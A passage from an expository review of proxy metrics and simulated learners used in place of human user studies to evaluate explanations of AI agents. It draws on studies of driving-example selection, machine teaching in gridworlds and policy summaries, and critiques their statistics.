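# Automatic Stand-ins for User Studies of AI Explanations

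## What explanation metrics are meant to measure

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in a sequence of situations, such as a delivery robot, a program that plays a video game, or the controller of a self-driving car. Each situation is called a state and consists of the information the agent has at that moment, such as its position, battery charge and camera images. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. In a modern agent, the policy is usually a neural network made up of numbers adjusted by training, and a person can learn almost nothing about what the agent will do by reading them. An explanation is anything people receive to help them understand and predict what the system does. It may be a sentence about one decision, a picture with the important parts marked, a set of if-then rules, or a policy summary, which is a small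 set of states and actions meant to convey how the agent behaves in general.

An explanation's success depends on its effect on the people who receive it, and a user study measures that effect directly. Researchers show the explanation to some participants but not others, then give everyone the same task, which is often to predict what the agent will do in states they haven't seen.

Most research on explanations does not test them on people, though the exact share is uncertain. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which only 128, or 0.7%, tested an explanation on people. That figure is probably too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "user feedback" but not "user study". They cite an earlier survey of 300 conference papers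 that put the share at one in five, and another survey, for reinforcement learning (which trains agents by reward), in which 17 of 25 papers had no user testing.

### Three levels of evaluation, and the price of people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the usual classification of evaluations, which sorts them by how much of the real situation they keep. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real job. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and researchers check whether they make fewer errors. Human-grounded evaluation keeps people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can do it. They might pick the better of two explanations, or predict the system's output from an input and an explanation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. Functionally-grounded evaluation has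 no participants. A researcher chooses a formal property, such as how few rules an explanation contains, and computes it as a stand-in for quality.

Proxy measures, the scores that researchers compute without participants and use in place of a user study's result, all belong to functionally-grounded evaluation. This is true even when a program takes a forward-simulation test, a task borrowed from human-grounded evaluation, because no human takes part. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of explanation in question, though they also allowed them for immature methods and where a human experiment would be unethical. They left open the question of which proxies suit which applications. To answer it, they suggested building a large table of real tasks against methods, with measured performance in every cell, but conceded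 that filling it would be expensive.

User studies become expensive because each combination of explanation method and setting needs its own participants. A researcher who wants to test 10 methods in 3 settings, with 20 participants per combination, needs 10 × 3 × 20 = 600 people. A control group without explanations in each setting adds another 60. Twenty per group is realistic, since *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used that number in its own study. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) paid about $4,000 for 173 participants at 90 minutes each. At that rate, a study with 600 people would cost roughly $14,000 and take 900 hours of participants' time, and the researcher would have to pay for a new study whenever the method changed.

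Researchers can economise on user studies by reusing participants or recruiting fewer of them, but both approaches have drawbacks. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, put the same 50 people through five conditions, with different questions in each. This suits explanations of single answers better than policy summaries, because a person who has learned an agent's habits from one summary cannot unlearn them before the next. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, spread 39 test sessions over ten conditions, and their 95% confidence intervals on the change in accuracy ran to roughly 9 to 13 points either side, too wide to detect a modest benefit. By comparison, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used a language model in place of the participant and ran 24,560 experimental settings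 for about $7.

### Four properties of an explanation

Four terms describe most of what proxies measure. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what actually produced the system's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and point out that an explanation can have either without the other. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the explanation, used as a predictor, gives the system's actual output. Coverage is the share of states, or of kinds of behaviour, about which the explanation gives any information. Simulatability is how well someone or something given the explanation predicts the system's output on new cases. Usage in the literature is looser. For example, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics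 for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, mention work that uses "fidelity" for faithfulness and completeness together.

None of the four guarantees another. Suppose a robot slows down near schools because its map marks the school zones, but the explanation given is that it slows down on yellow road paint. If every school zone in town has yellow paint and no other street does, this explanation predicts every slowdown. It therefore has perfect fidelity, and a person who learns it will also predict perfectly, even though it is false. The error would show only in a town where the paint doesn't match the school zones.

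Conversely, an explanation can be faithful without helping people predict what the robot will do. A complete printout of the robot's neural network is as faithful as an explanation can be, because it covers every state and a computer running it will reproduce every action, but nobody could predict a turn from it. People fail to simulate even much smaller models. Arora and colleagues recount an experiment in which participants could simulate a linear model of house prices with two features but not one with eight. Coverage is also separate from correctness. "The robot always goes straight" applies to every state but is often wrong, while an exact rule for what happens at 5% battery is always right but almost never applies.

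Researchers disagree about whether a simulation test can also test faithfulness. Xie and colleagues present such tests as a way to learn how faithful explanations are from the picture people form of the system. Wachowiak and colleagues hold that neither users' perceptions nor their performance can establish faithfulness. The paint rule supports the stricter view, because an account that gets the cause wrong can still lead to good predictions.

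### The general score

For agents, Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, state the prediction test formally. There is a policy π, a state s and an explanation E, and the question is whether a user can pick out the agent's action π(s) from the possible actions. Write L for the learner, who may be a person or a program. The general score is then

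gain(E) = Pr[ L(s, E) = π(s) ] − Pr[ L(s, no explanation) = π(s) ]

where s ranges over a set of test states. The left-hand term is the chance that a learner with the explanation names the agent's action. The right-hand term is the no-explanation baseline, the same test without the explanation.

Leaving out the baseline can make an explanation look much more useful than it is. Xie and colleagues asked people to predict whether a question-answering system had answered correctly. Their explanation consisted of simpler sub-questions and the system's answers to them. Participants who saw it were right 63.5% of the time, compared with 58.2% for participants who saw only the system's original answer, a difference of 5.3 points. Comparing the 63.5% with random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, would have put the benefit at 13.5 points.

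The subtraction is fair only if the two conditions differ in nothing but the explanations. Hase and Bansal had people study the same examples first without and then with explanations, and tested them on other inputs. Separate test inputs matter because an explanation can reveal the system's answer without conveying how the system reached it, which researchers call label leakage. Hase and Bansal also required a prediction for every input, so that an explanation that covers few inputs could not score well on those alone. Agents pose a further problem even when the comparison is fair, because they may take thousands of actions in pursuit of a goal. Gyevnar and Towers warn that a person who predicts these actions one at a time may learn little about the larger plan.

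### A worked example: the robot's log

The choice of test states can decide the result. For example, an invented delivery robot has a log of 1,000 decisions, and in each it chooses to go on, turn, stop, or head for the charger. A policy summary explains ordinary driving perfectly and leaves out everything else. A learner with the summary gets every driving decision right and guesses at random among the four actions on the rest.

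| Behaviour | Decisions in the log | Learner's accuracy | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 900 | 100% | 900 |
| Crossings | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| Low battery | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Whole log | 1,000 | 92.5% | 925 |

The same summary can have very different scores, all of them correct, depending on how they are calculated. Accuracy is 92.5% averaged over decisions, which looks like near-complete understanding, but (100 + 25 + 25) / 3 = 50% averaged over the three behaviours. Coverage is 90% of decisions but only one of the three behaviours. Fidelity is 100% on the decisions that the summary addresses, and 90% on the whole log if a case without a prediction counts as a miss.

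A rival summary explains crossings and low battery perfectly but omits driving. On the log it scores (225 + 80 + 20) / 1,000 = 32.5%, far below the driving summary, but averaged over behaviours it scores 75%, which is higher. No formula can settle which summary is better, because that depends on what the reader needs it for. Someone who wants to know what the robot will do in the next minute should prefer the driving summary, while someone deciding whether it may cross roads should prefer the rival.

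The measured gain also depends on the baseline. If a learner without an explanation guesses at random on every decision, its accuracy is 25%, and the driving summary adds 67.5 points. But ordinary driving is fairly predictable. If the unaided learner gets 80% of the driving decisions right from common sense and still guesses on the non-driving decisions, its accuracy is (720 + 25) / 1,000 = 74.5%. The gain is then only 18 points, even though the summary and the robot are the same.

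### What it means for a proxy to agree with people

A proxy is useful if it leads to the same conclusion a user study would. Papers often report that the two "agree", which can mean four different things: the proxy matches people's level of performance, produces the same ranking of explanations, shows the same direction of effect relative to the baseline, or gives the same answer in each case.

Suppose people predict the robot correctly 70% of the time with summary A, 60% with summary B and 50% with neither, while a simulated learner scores 95%, 90% and 70%. The simulated scores are 20 to 30 points too high, but they rank the summaries correctly and correctly show that both help. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) compares this to two miscalibrated thermometers that still put temperatures in the correct order. The ranking of two explanations is safe whenever the proxy's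 errors on them differ by less than the gap between the human scores. Here the errors on A and B are 25 and 30 points, a difference of 5, and the human gap is 10. If people had scored 67% with B, the same errors would have put B at 97%, ahead of A. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a larger difference in errors can also favor the explanation that helps people more. This suggests that rankings are least reliable among explanations that help people about equally, which is where researchers most want help choosing.

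Agreement in sign is a weaker requirement. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compares simulated and real user studies of fraud detection, and in both, none of the explanations beat the condition without one. This agreement is weak, since a test too insensitive to detect any effect would have given the same result. A correct ranking of the explanations does not guarantee the correct sign either. A simulated learner may rank explanation A above B and both above the baseline, while people also do better with A than with B but do worse with either than with no explanation.

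Case-by-case agreement is the most demanding standard. A person and a program that are each right on 70% of states may give the same answer on as few as 40% of them, if they never go wrong on the same state. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which states will mislead the robot's operators, but hardly at all to someone choosing between two summaries. Matching accuracy levels matter when the question is whether operators will be right often enough, but careful users of proxies do not promise such a match. Chen and colleagues, who train models to stand in for participants, say that the model's accuracy is not a forecast of human accuracy and that only statistically significant differences between explanations deserve attention.

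Some user studies measure performance, such as the share of actions that participants predict correctly, while others collect ratings of how clear, satisfying or trustworthy the explanation seemed. Gyevnar and Towers see a use for ratings but object that they reveal only users' opinions and may change with the wording of a question or the make-up of the group. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), users' satisfaction with the agent had almost no correlation with their errors, so a proxy that predicts ratings may fail to predict performance, and vice versa. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) concerns explanations that describe how an input would have to change for the output to change, and reports that the usual automated metrics align only weakly with people's judgments of quality. Because the study used ratings, it cannot show whether the same metrics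 would predict how well people perform with those explanations.

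## Choosing examples of a self-driving car's behaviour

Researchers can use a simulated learner to choose explanations as well as score them. A program tests many possible examples of the car's behaviour on the learner and keeps those that teach it the most. People will benefit from the same examples only if they learn in roughly the same way as the simulated learner.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling robots to communicate their objectives*, tried this with a simulated self-driving car. They wanted passengers who had watched a few short examples to predict how the car would drive in traffic they had never seen it handle. The work first appeared as a conference paper in 2017, and Huang's doctoral thesis, *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (2019), describes it in detail.

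### The car's reward and the learner's beliefs

The car always takes the path with the highest reward, and the reward is a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the other car, changes of speed, departure from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. For a path ξ,

reward(ξ) = θ · μ(ξ) = θ₁μ₁(ξ) + … + θ₅μ₅(ξ)

where μ(ξ) holds the total of each feature along the path and θ holds the weights. An aggressive car and a defensive car have the same features but different weights. The simulated learner knows the features and has to work out the true weights, θ*, from the car's behaviour, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It starts with 1,000 candidate weightings, all equally likely, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

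P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ)

The term P(ξ | θ) is the probability the learner would assign to the path ξ if the car had the weights θ. The learners that Huang and colleagues compared differ only in this term.

The examples come from 21,216 driving situations, each with three lanes and one other car. In two-thirds of them, the other car never gets in the way, so the self-driving car's behaviour reveals little about its weights. The rest fall into three classes, each with two possible strategies for the self-driving car.

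| Class | Situations | The car's two strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Merging into an occupied lane | 3,536 | Merge in front, or merge behind |
| Slower car ahead ("braking") | 1,768 | Stay behind it, or change lanes and pass |
| Car close behind ("tailgating") | 1,768 | Change lanes, or speed up |

The program selects examples greedily. It works out the car's best path in every situation, finds the one that would most raise the learner's belief in θ*, and adds it to the list of examples. It repeats this until no further example raises that belief, up to a maximum of ten times.

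### Exact and approximate learners

An exact learner sets P(ξ | θ) to 1 if ξ is a best possible path under θ, and to 0 otherwise. A single path that is even slightly wrong for a candidate therefore eliminates it for good. Huang and colleagues doubted that people could do this, since a passenger cannot see a path to the centimetre or tell the best path from one that is almost as good. Their approximate learners instead use the distance d between the path the car took, ξ*, and the path ξ_θ that the candidate weights would have produced. The distance can have two kinds of effect:

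deterministic: P(ξ* | θ) ∝ 1 if d ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

probabilistic: P(ξ* | θ) ∝ e^(−λd)

With the deterministic effect, a candidate survives until the car does something that differs from its prediction by more than the tolerance τ. With the probabilistic effect, no candidate ever disappears, but those that predict badly lose weight, and λ sets how fast. Huang and colleagues measured the distance itself in three ways:

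- **Reward:** d = θ · μ(ξ_θ) − θ · μ(ξ*), the amount by which the observed path falls short of the best one, judged by the candidate's own weights.
- **Euclidean:** the straight-line distance between the car's positions on the two paths, averaged over time. This describes a learner who confuses paths that look alike.
- **Strategy:** 0 if both paths follow the same strategy, such as merging in front, and infinite if they don't.

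Combining the two effects with the three distances would give six learners, but one distance is always either 0 or infinite and gives the same result under both effects, so there are five.

An invented example shows why an approximate learner needs more examples. Suppose the learner has three candidates for the car's weights: the true weights, a timid weighting and a hurried one. On an empty road, all three would produce the same driving. The table gives the average distance between the car's actual path and the path each wrong candidate predicts.

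| Situation | Timid | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0 m | 0 m |
| Merging | 6 m (merges behind, not in front) | 1 m (merges in front, slightly closer) |
| Tailgating | 0.5 m (changes lanes slightly earlier) | 5 m (speeds up, does not change lanes) |

The exact learner needs only the merging example. Both wrong candidates predict a different path, so the learner rules them out, and its belief in the true weights rises from 1/3 to 1. No further example can raise it, so the program stops.

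A deterministic learner with a tolerance of 2 m eliminates the timid candidate after the merging example but keeps the hurried one, whose prediction was 1 m off. The learner's belief in the true weights is then 1/2, and it reaches 1 only after the tailgating example. For a probabilistic learner with λ = 0.5 per metre, the merging example multiplies the timid candidate's weight by e^(−3) ≈ 0.05 and the hurried one's by e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, so belief in the true weights is 1 / (1 + 0.05 + 0.61) ≈ 0.60. The tailgating example raises it to about 0.92.

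With the 1,000 candidates, the program again chose a single example for the exact learner, because in one situation every wrong weighting led to a path at least slightly different from the true one. The approximate learners got more examples, partly because of how Huang and colleagues set τ and λ. They expected people to need several examples, so from a range of powers of ten they picked the values that produced the most examples while still letting the learner make progress. They did not fit these values to human data.

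### What people learned from the examples

The user study had six groups, one for the exact learner and one for each of the five approximate learners. Each participant watched the examples chosen for one learner and then answered questions about six new situations, two from each class in the table of strategies. Each question showed four paths, and participants picked the one they thought best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The confidence rating was added to their score if the answer was correct and subtracted if it was wrong. Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people online and dropped 30 who failed an attention check, which left 161.

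Most of the approximate learners did not produce much better scores than the exact learner. The exception was the deterministic learner with Euclidean distance, whose examples led to significantly higher scores than the exact learner's single example (p = 0.025, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). The higher scores were not simply due to showing people more examples, because the number of examples in a group had almost no correlation with its scores (r = 0.03).

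The result is weaker than its p-value suggests. Huang and colleagues chose the best of five learners by their scores and then compared it with the exact learner on those same scores. A standard correction for choosing among five learners multiplies the p-value by five, which gives 0.125. However, in a simulation before the study, they had taught each kind of simulated learner with the examples chosen for every other kind, and the examples based on Euclidean distance worked best across all of them. This makes it less likely that Euclidean distance came out best in the study by chance, but the evidence that people learn this way is still weak.

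A second comparison tested whether chosen examples work better than random ones. Another 33 people, of whom 28 passed the attention check, watched eight situations picked at random, as if they had ridden in the car for a while. The best approximate learner's examples led to higher scores than the random ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The exact learner's example seems to have been worse than random. No group took the test without seeing examples, so the study cannot show how much examples improve scores compared with no explanation.

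### Coverage of strategies

Participants did well on questions about a strategy they had seen in an example. If they had seen only the opposite strategy, they did worse than if they had seen neither. Someone who has seen the car merge only in front of others apparently concludes that it always does so.

Huang turned this into a count of helpful examples for each strategy A, where B is the other strategy in the same class:

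helpful(A) = number of examples of A, if there are any; otherwise −(number of examples of B)

With two examples of merging in front and none of merging behind, the count is +2 for a question whose answer is to merge in front and −2 for one whose answer is to merge behind. The correlation between this count and people's scores was 0.83, which is very high for a study of this kind, partly because each data point is a group's average score on a question, which removes the differences between individuals.

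None of the learner models predicted this. The exact learner needs only one example, and an approximate learner that has found the right weights can derive both strategies from them, even if it has not seen both. The simulated learner's belief in θ* can therefore be close to 1 although a person who saw the same examples would get half the merging questions wrong.

The remedy was to add a term to the quantity that the program maximises:

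P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) + ν × (number of strategies that appear among the examples)

The program sets ν to 0 while some new example would noticeably raise the learner's belief in θ*. Once no example would do so, it sets ν to 1 and adds examples of the strategies still missing. If several situations would show a missing strategy, it chooses the one most informative to the approximate learner.

Huang and colleagues tested this on 63 new people, of whom 53 passed the attention check. One group saw the best approximate learner's examples with coverage added. The other had coverage alone and saw one random example from each of eight categories, two for each of the three classes and two for uneventful situations. The first group scored highest and beat the earlier random group (p = 0.049), but the coverage-only group did not beat it significantly (p = 0.159). Huang and colleagues conclude that coverage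 and the learner model are both useful and work best together.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A p-value of 0.049 would not survive a correction for multiple comparisons, as Huang concedes. One group passed the significance threshold and the other missed it, but this does not show that the learner model helped, because the two groups may not differ significantly from each other, and Huang reports no direct comparison. The overall effect of coverage has a reported p-value of 0.07, but the F statistic given with it (1.82, with 1 and 107 degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.18. The two figures agree only if 1.82 is a t statistic.

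The test also favoured sets of examples that covered all six strategies, because it had one question for each. As with the invented robot's log, showing rare situations would raise scores less if the test drew situations in proportion to how often they occur.

### A prediction or a pattern found afterwards?

Huang and colleagues say they noticed the link between coverage and human scores afterwards, while looking for reasons why their chosen examples had failed to beat random ones. Their formula for helpful examples, including its negative half, describes the same data that suggested it, so the 0.83 overstates how well the count would predict a new group's scores. The idea was not new to them by the 2017 paper, since an earlier workshop abstract by Huang, Held and colleagues, *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, already mentions the importance of coverage and an algorithm that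 combines it with a noisy learner. But the only real test of the link as a prediction is the follow-up with 53 people, where the result was in the expected direction but not conclusive.

The 2019 journal version added what Huang and colleagues call a stronger model of human learning. In this model, people predict the car's behaviour both by inferring its weights and by remembering what it did in similar situations, as an imitation learner would. The model takes the lower of the two resulting probabilities. This would explain why coverage matters, since a person expects the car to merge behind only if that fits the weights they have inferred and they have seen it merge behind before.

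Huang compared the model's predictions with the confidence ratings that participants had given to each path. Predictions from inference alone correlated with the ratings at 0.34 to 0.40, those from memory alone at 0.40, and those from the combined models at 0.40 to 0.61, depending on which approximate learner supplied the inference. The ratings came from the earlier studies, so the designers already knew the pattern that the combined model explains, and they did not use the model to choose new examples for new people.

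The journal version also tested what happens when the program's model of the learner is wrong. Teaching became much less effective when the simulated learner ignored a feature that affected the car's driving, such as changes of speed. An exact learner of this kind usually rejected the correct weights, because the car kept behaving in ways that the remaining features could not explain. Approximate learners that ignored changes of speed produced results much like those of the human participants, which led Huang to suspect that people watching a video had not noticed the car braking and accelerating. Learners that needed twice as much evidence to drop a candidate hardly learned from any set of examples. These tests used only simulated learners, but they suggest that a proxy of this kind can fail because of details that nobody has measured in people.

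### Informative lessons and hard questions

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested more directly whether examples that a computation rates as informative teach people more. Their agents move around small grids, and one of them delivers packages and loses reward for entering mud. Lee and colleagues dropped the fixed list of candidate weightings, which has to include the true one for the method of Huang and colleagues to work. In the new method, each demonstration rules out a region of possible weights. If the agent takes two extra steps to avoid some mud, for example, then entering the mud must lose it at least as much reward as taking two steps. The region that remains contains every weighting under which the demonstration is still the best behaviour. The smaller the area of this region, the more informative the demonstration.

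In their first study, 54 people watched two or three demonstrations of low, medium or maximum informativeness in each of three grid worlds, and then had to produce the agent's best route in new grids. If the measure were a good proxy, the group with maximum informativeness should have done best, but it got 61% of the routes right, compared with 65% for medium and 67% for low. The differences were not significant. Groups of 18 may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, but the results show no sign of one. Participants also rated the demonstrations that scored highest on the measure as the least informative.

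The same measure worked very well for test questions. A route with a small area is the best route under only a few weightings, so someone with a rough idea of the weights will probably get it wrong. Across the paper's two studies, with 162 participants, people correctly answered 89% of the questions with a large area, 68% of those with a medium area and 36% of those with a small area. The area seems to measure how precisely a person must know the weights to answer a question, but it does not measure whether the person can get that knowledge from a demonstration, which an exact learner does automatically.

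In their second study, participants who saw uncluttered demonstrations, each similar to the one before, got 45% of the hard questions right, compared with 31% for those who saw cluttered and dissimilar ones. The area doesn't take clutter or similarity into account. Some participants also described memorising moves rather than weighing up costs, which an IRL learner cannot represent.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to fix the measure by accounting for what the learner already believes. After seeing the agent take two extra steps to avoid mud, a person may expect it to take four extra steps as well. But this agent treats crossing mud as only as bad as taking three extra steps, so it goes straight through. This surprises the person and shows that mud is no worse for the agent than four extra steps. The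 new method picks the demonstrations that differ most from what the learner would expect at each point, while the old one compares the agent's route only with routes that depart from it by a single action.

The 216 participants did no better overall with the new method. They got 44% of the hard questions right, compared with 37% under the old method, but only 83% of the easy ones, compared with 90%. Which method is better therefore depends on which of the agent's decisions a person needs to predict. Neither the total scores nor the final area, which was the same for all the sets of demonstrations, shows this difference. Human accuracy again followed question difficulty closely, falling from 86% on easy questions to 71% on medium ones and 40% on hard ones.

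Researchers still propose such methods before testing them on people. One, published in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), selects demonstrations by how well they convey an agent's reward, with human studies left to future work.

In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) instead used a program that tests the participant between demonstrations. After a wrong answer, the program updates its estimate of what the participant believes, then shows a correction and another demonstration aimed at the mistake. Compared with a baseline, this reduced the regret in people's test answers (the reward their routes lost relative to the best route) by 43%. The 43% is for the whole method, including the extra tests and feedback, so it doesn't show how much the better model of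 the learner contributed. Because the model now needs answers from the person it describes, it can no longer replace a user study.

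## Policy summaries scored by a simulated learner

Huang and colleagues combined inference and memory in one model of the passenger, but only after seeing the human results. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, treated the two as competing accounts of how people learn. One of their simulated learners copies what the agent did in similar states, and the other works out what the agent is trying to achieve. They built a policy summary for each learner and gave both summaries to both learners. They then gave people the same summaries and test questions, so the human and simulated scores can be compared directly.

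### The objective

A summary T is a list of k states with the action the agent took in each. A learner M studies the list and rebuilds the policy by predicting an action for every state that is not on it. The best summary is the one from which M rebuilds the policy most accurately:

maximise ρ( π̂(T, M), π* ) over all summaries T with |T| = k

Here π* is the agent's real policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy that M rebuilds from T, and ρ measures how similar the two are. If ρ is the share of unseen states in which both policies choose the same action, it equals the left-hand term of the general score, with a program as the learner. The no-explanation baseline doesn't affect which summary is chosen, because it is the same for all of them.

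Other methods show the states in which the agent's choice of action matters most. Under this objective, a state belongs in the summary only if it helps M predict the agent's actions in other states, so the selection of states depends entirely on M. Finding the best summary also requires a shortcut, because there are far too many to try them all. In one test environment, a grid of 81 tiles with k = 24, there are about 2 × 10²⁰ possible summaries.

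### The learner that imitates

The imitation learning (IL) model is a Gaussian random field. It treats states as points in a network and links each pair with a strength equal to their similarity. The actions in the summary spread along these links, and each unseen state gets the weighted average of its neighbours' scores.

Suppose a delivery robot's summary has one state in which the robot turned left and one in which it turned right. An unseen state has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. Its score for "left" is (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the learner predicts a left turn.

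Unseen states also influence one another. Add a state Y, with a similarity of 0.6 to X, 0.2 to the right-turn example and none to the left-turn example. The two scores now depend on each other:

left(X) = (0.8 + 0.6 × left(Y)) / 1.6

left(Y) = (0.6 × left(X)) / 0.8

The solution is about 0.70 for X and 0.52 for Y. The learner therefore predicts a left turn in Y too, although the only example Y directly resembles is a right turn. Its predictions don't take into account why the robot turns.

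To build a summary for this learner, the program adds one state at a time. It knows the agent's action everywhere, so it can try each candidate and count the errors that would remain:

next state = argmin over (s, a) of Σ 1[ a′ ≠ π̂⁺(s′) ]

π̂⁺ is the policy the learner rebuilds with (s, a) added, and the sum counts the other unseen states s′ where π̂⁺ mispredicts the agent's action a′. Building a 24-state summary on the 81-tile grid this way takes 1,668 trials.

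The formula printed in the paper has "=" where it needs "≠", so it minimises the number of correct predictions instead of the number of errors. If one candidate would leave 2 errors in 9 unseen states and another would leave 6, the program should choose the first, but under the printed formula it would choose the second, which gives 3 correct predictions rather than 7. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Lage and colleagues describe the step in words as minimising the loss. The IL learner also predicts 89% of unseen states correctly with one of the resulting summaries, which would be hard to explain if the program had chosen the least helpful examples.

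### The learner that infers rewards

The inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) model infers the agent's reward, as the learners in the driving study did. On the grid, the reward depends on a tile's colour, and the five colours are worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100. The learner sees the colours but not their values. Each action in the summary yields one inequality for every action a′ that the agent could have taken instead:

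w · ( μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′) ) ≥ 0

The weights w are the values of the colours. The term μ(s, a) measures how often the agent will visit each colour if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later visits counting for less.

For example, suppose the agent crosses two yellow tiles when it could have crossed one red tile. If we ignore the discount on later visits, the difference is two more yellow visits and one fewer red, so 2 × yellow − red must be at least 0. Rewards of −10 for yellow and −100 for red satisfy this, because −20 + 100 = 80. Rewards of −10 and −15 give −5, so the learner can discard them. As in the earlier example of the agent that avoids mud, the learner keeps only the rewards under which the actions shown are the best available.

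The program that builds the IRL summary picks the few trajectories (short runs of consecutive states and actions) whose inequalities together rule out as much as the agent's full policy would. If these contain fewer than k states, it fills the remaining places with random trajectories, so part of an IRL summary may be arbitrary.

Usually many rewards fit the examples. The learner, maximum-entropy IRL, picks one that would lead to the same pattern of visits as the examples, while assuming as little else as possible. It then plans the agent's behaviour from that reward. It uses the same calculations as one of the approximate learners in the driving study.

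### The cost of a mismatch in simulation

Lage and colleagues ran both learners in three environments:

- **Gridworld:** a 9 × 9 grid of coloured tiles, on which the agent moves in four directions or stops.
- **Pac-Man:** a small version of the arcade game, with one food pellet, walls on three sides of it and one ghost that chases the player.
- **HIV treatment:** a simulated patient with six blood measurements, for whom the agent prescribes either of two drugs, both or neither.

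They scored each learner on its accuracy in unseen states and on the reward an agent would lose by following the rebuilt policy, then averaged the results over 75 runs.

When each learner was given a summary built for it, the IL learner was more accurate in Pac-Man and HIV treatment, and the IRL learner was more accurate in the gridworld. The gridworld agent maximises a reward based on colours, so the IRL learner can represent its policy perfectly. The IL learner was given the colours of a tile and its neighbours but no map, so it could not determine the direction of a distant goal.

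Almost every learner did best with the summary built for it, and most did much worse with the other. There were two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the IRL learner did about as well with the IL summary as with its own. In HIV treatment, the IL learner lost little reward with one of the IRL summaries, despite predicting many actions wrongly. A wrong prediction may reduce reward only slightly when two treatments work about equally well.

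A mismatch can do less harm than this. In a companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019), Lage and colleagues compared several versions of each summary. In Pac-Man, IRL summaries made of two-step trajectories worked better for the IL learner than those made of longer ones. In HIV treatment, an IL summary with a broader notion of similarity worked better for the IRL learner than one with a narrower notion. In the gridworld, no version worked well for both learners. A designer who doesn't know how users learn could therefore look for a summary that suits both models, but may not find one.

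### The same test with people

For the human study, Lage and colleagues used the gridworld and HIV treatment environments but left out Pac-Man, since people might already have ideas about how to play it. They disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood measurements. In each environment, they chose one IL summary, one IRL summary and nine test states so that each simulated learner did well with its own summary and badly with the other, as in the larger simulations. The table gives the simulated accuracies for the chosen summaries.

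| Environment and learner | All unseen states, IL summary | All unseen states, IRL summary | Nine test states, IL summary | Nine test states, IRL summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, IL learner | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| HIV, IRL learner | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Gridworld, IL learner | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Gridworld, IRL learner | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The nine test states overstate how much a mismatch reduces the IL learner's accuracy. In HIV treatment, the wrong summary lowers its accuracy by 13 points across all unseen states but by 33 points on the test, possibly because the researchers spread the test states evenly over the agent's actions. As with the robot's log, this lowers the score of a learner that is right only about the most common behaviour.

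Lage and colleagues recruited 147 people online, 72 for HIV treatment and 75 for the gridworld, and showed each person one of the two summaries. In the HIV task, the summary showed 12 states, each as a bar chart of the six measurements with the agent's treatment written above it. In the gridworld, it showed the whole coloured grid with 24 of the agent's actions drawn as arrows. After a comprehension quiz and three practice questions, participants predicted the agent's action in the nine test states, with the summary still on the screen, and then described in their own words how they had decided.

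In HIV treatment, people who saw the IL summary predicted 45% of the actions correctly, compared with 33% for people who saw the IRL summary (p < 0.001). Random guessing among the four treatments would score 25%. 78% of participants reported some form of imitation, such as looking for the most similar chart in the summary, and only one person described inferring a goal. Even among those who saw the IRL summary, most said they had matched charts.

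In the gridworld, accuracy did not differ significantly between the IL summary (38%) and the IRL summary (37%). Guessing among the five actions would score 20%. The paper gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.24, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.5 or more, which is even further from significance. Participants' strategies varied more than in the HIV task. About 27% described inferring a goal and 15% described imitation, while the other answers were too vague to classify. The 20 people who described goal inference got 66% of the actions right, compared with 27% for the 11 who described imitation.

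No group took either test without a summary, and none saw a summary of randomly chosen states. The study therefore compares the two kinds of summary, but it cannot show how much either one helped, or whether building a summary for a simulated learner is better than picking states at random.

### How well the simulation predicted people

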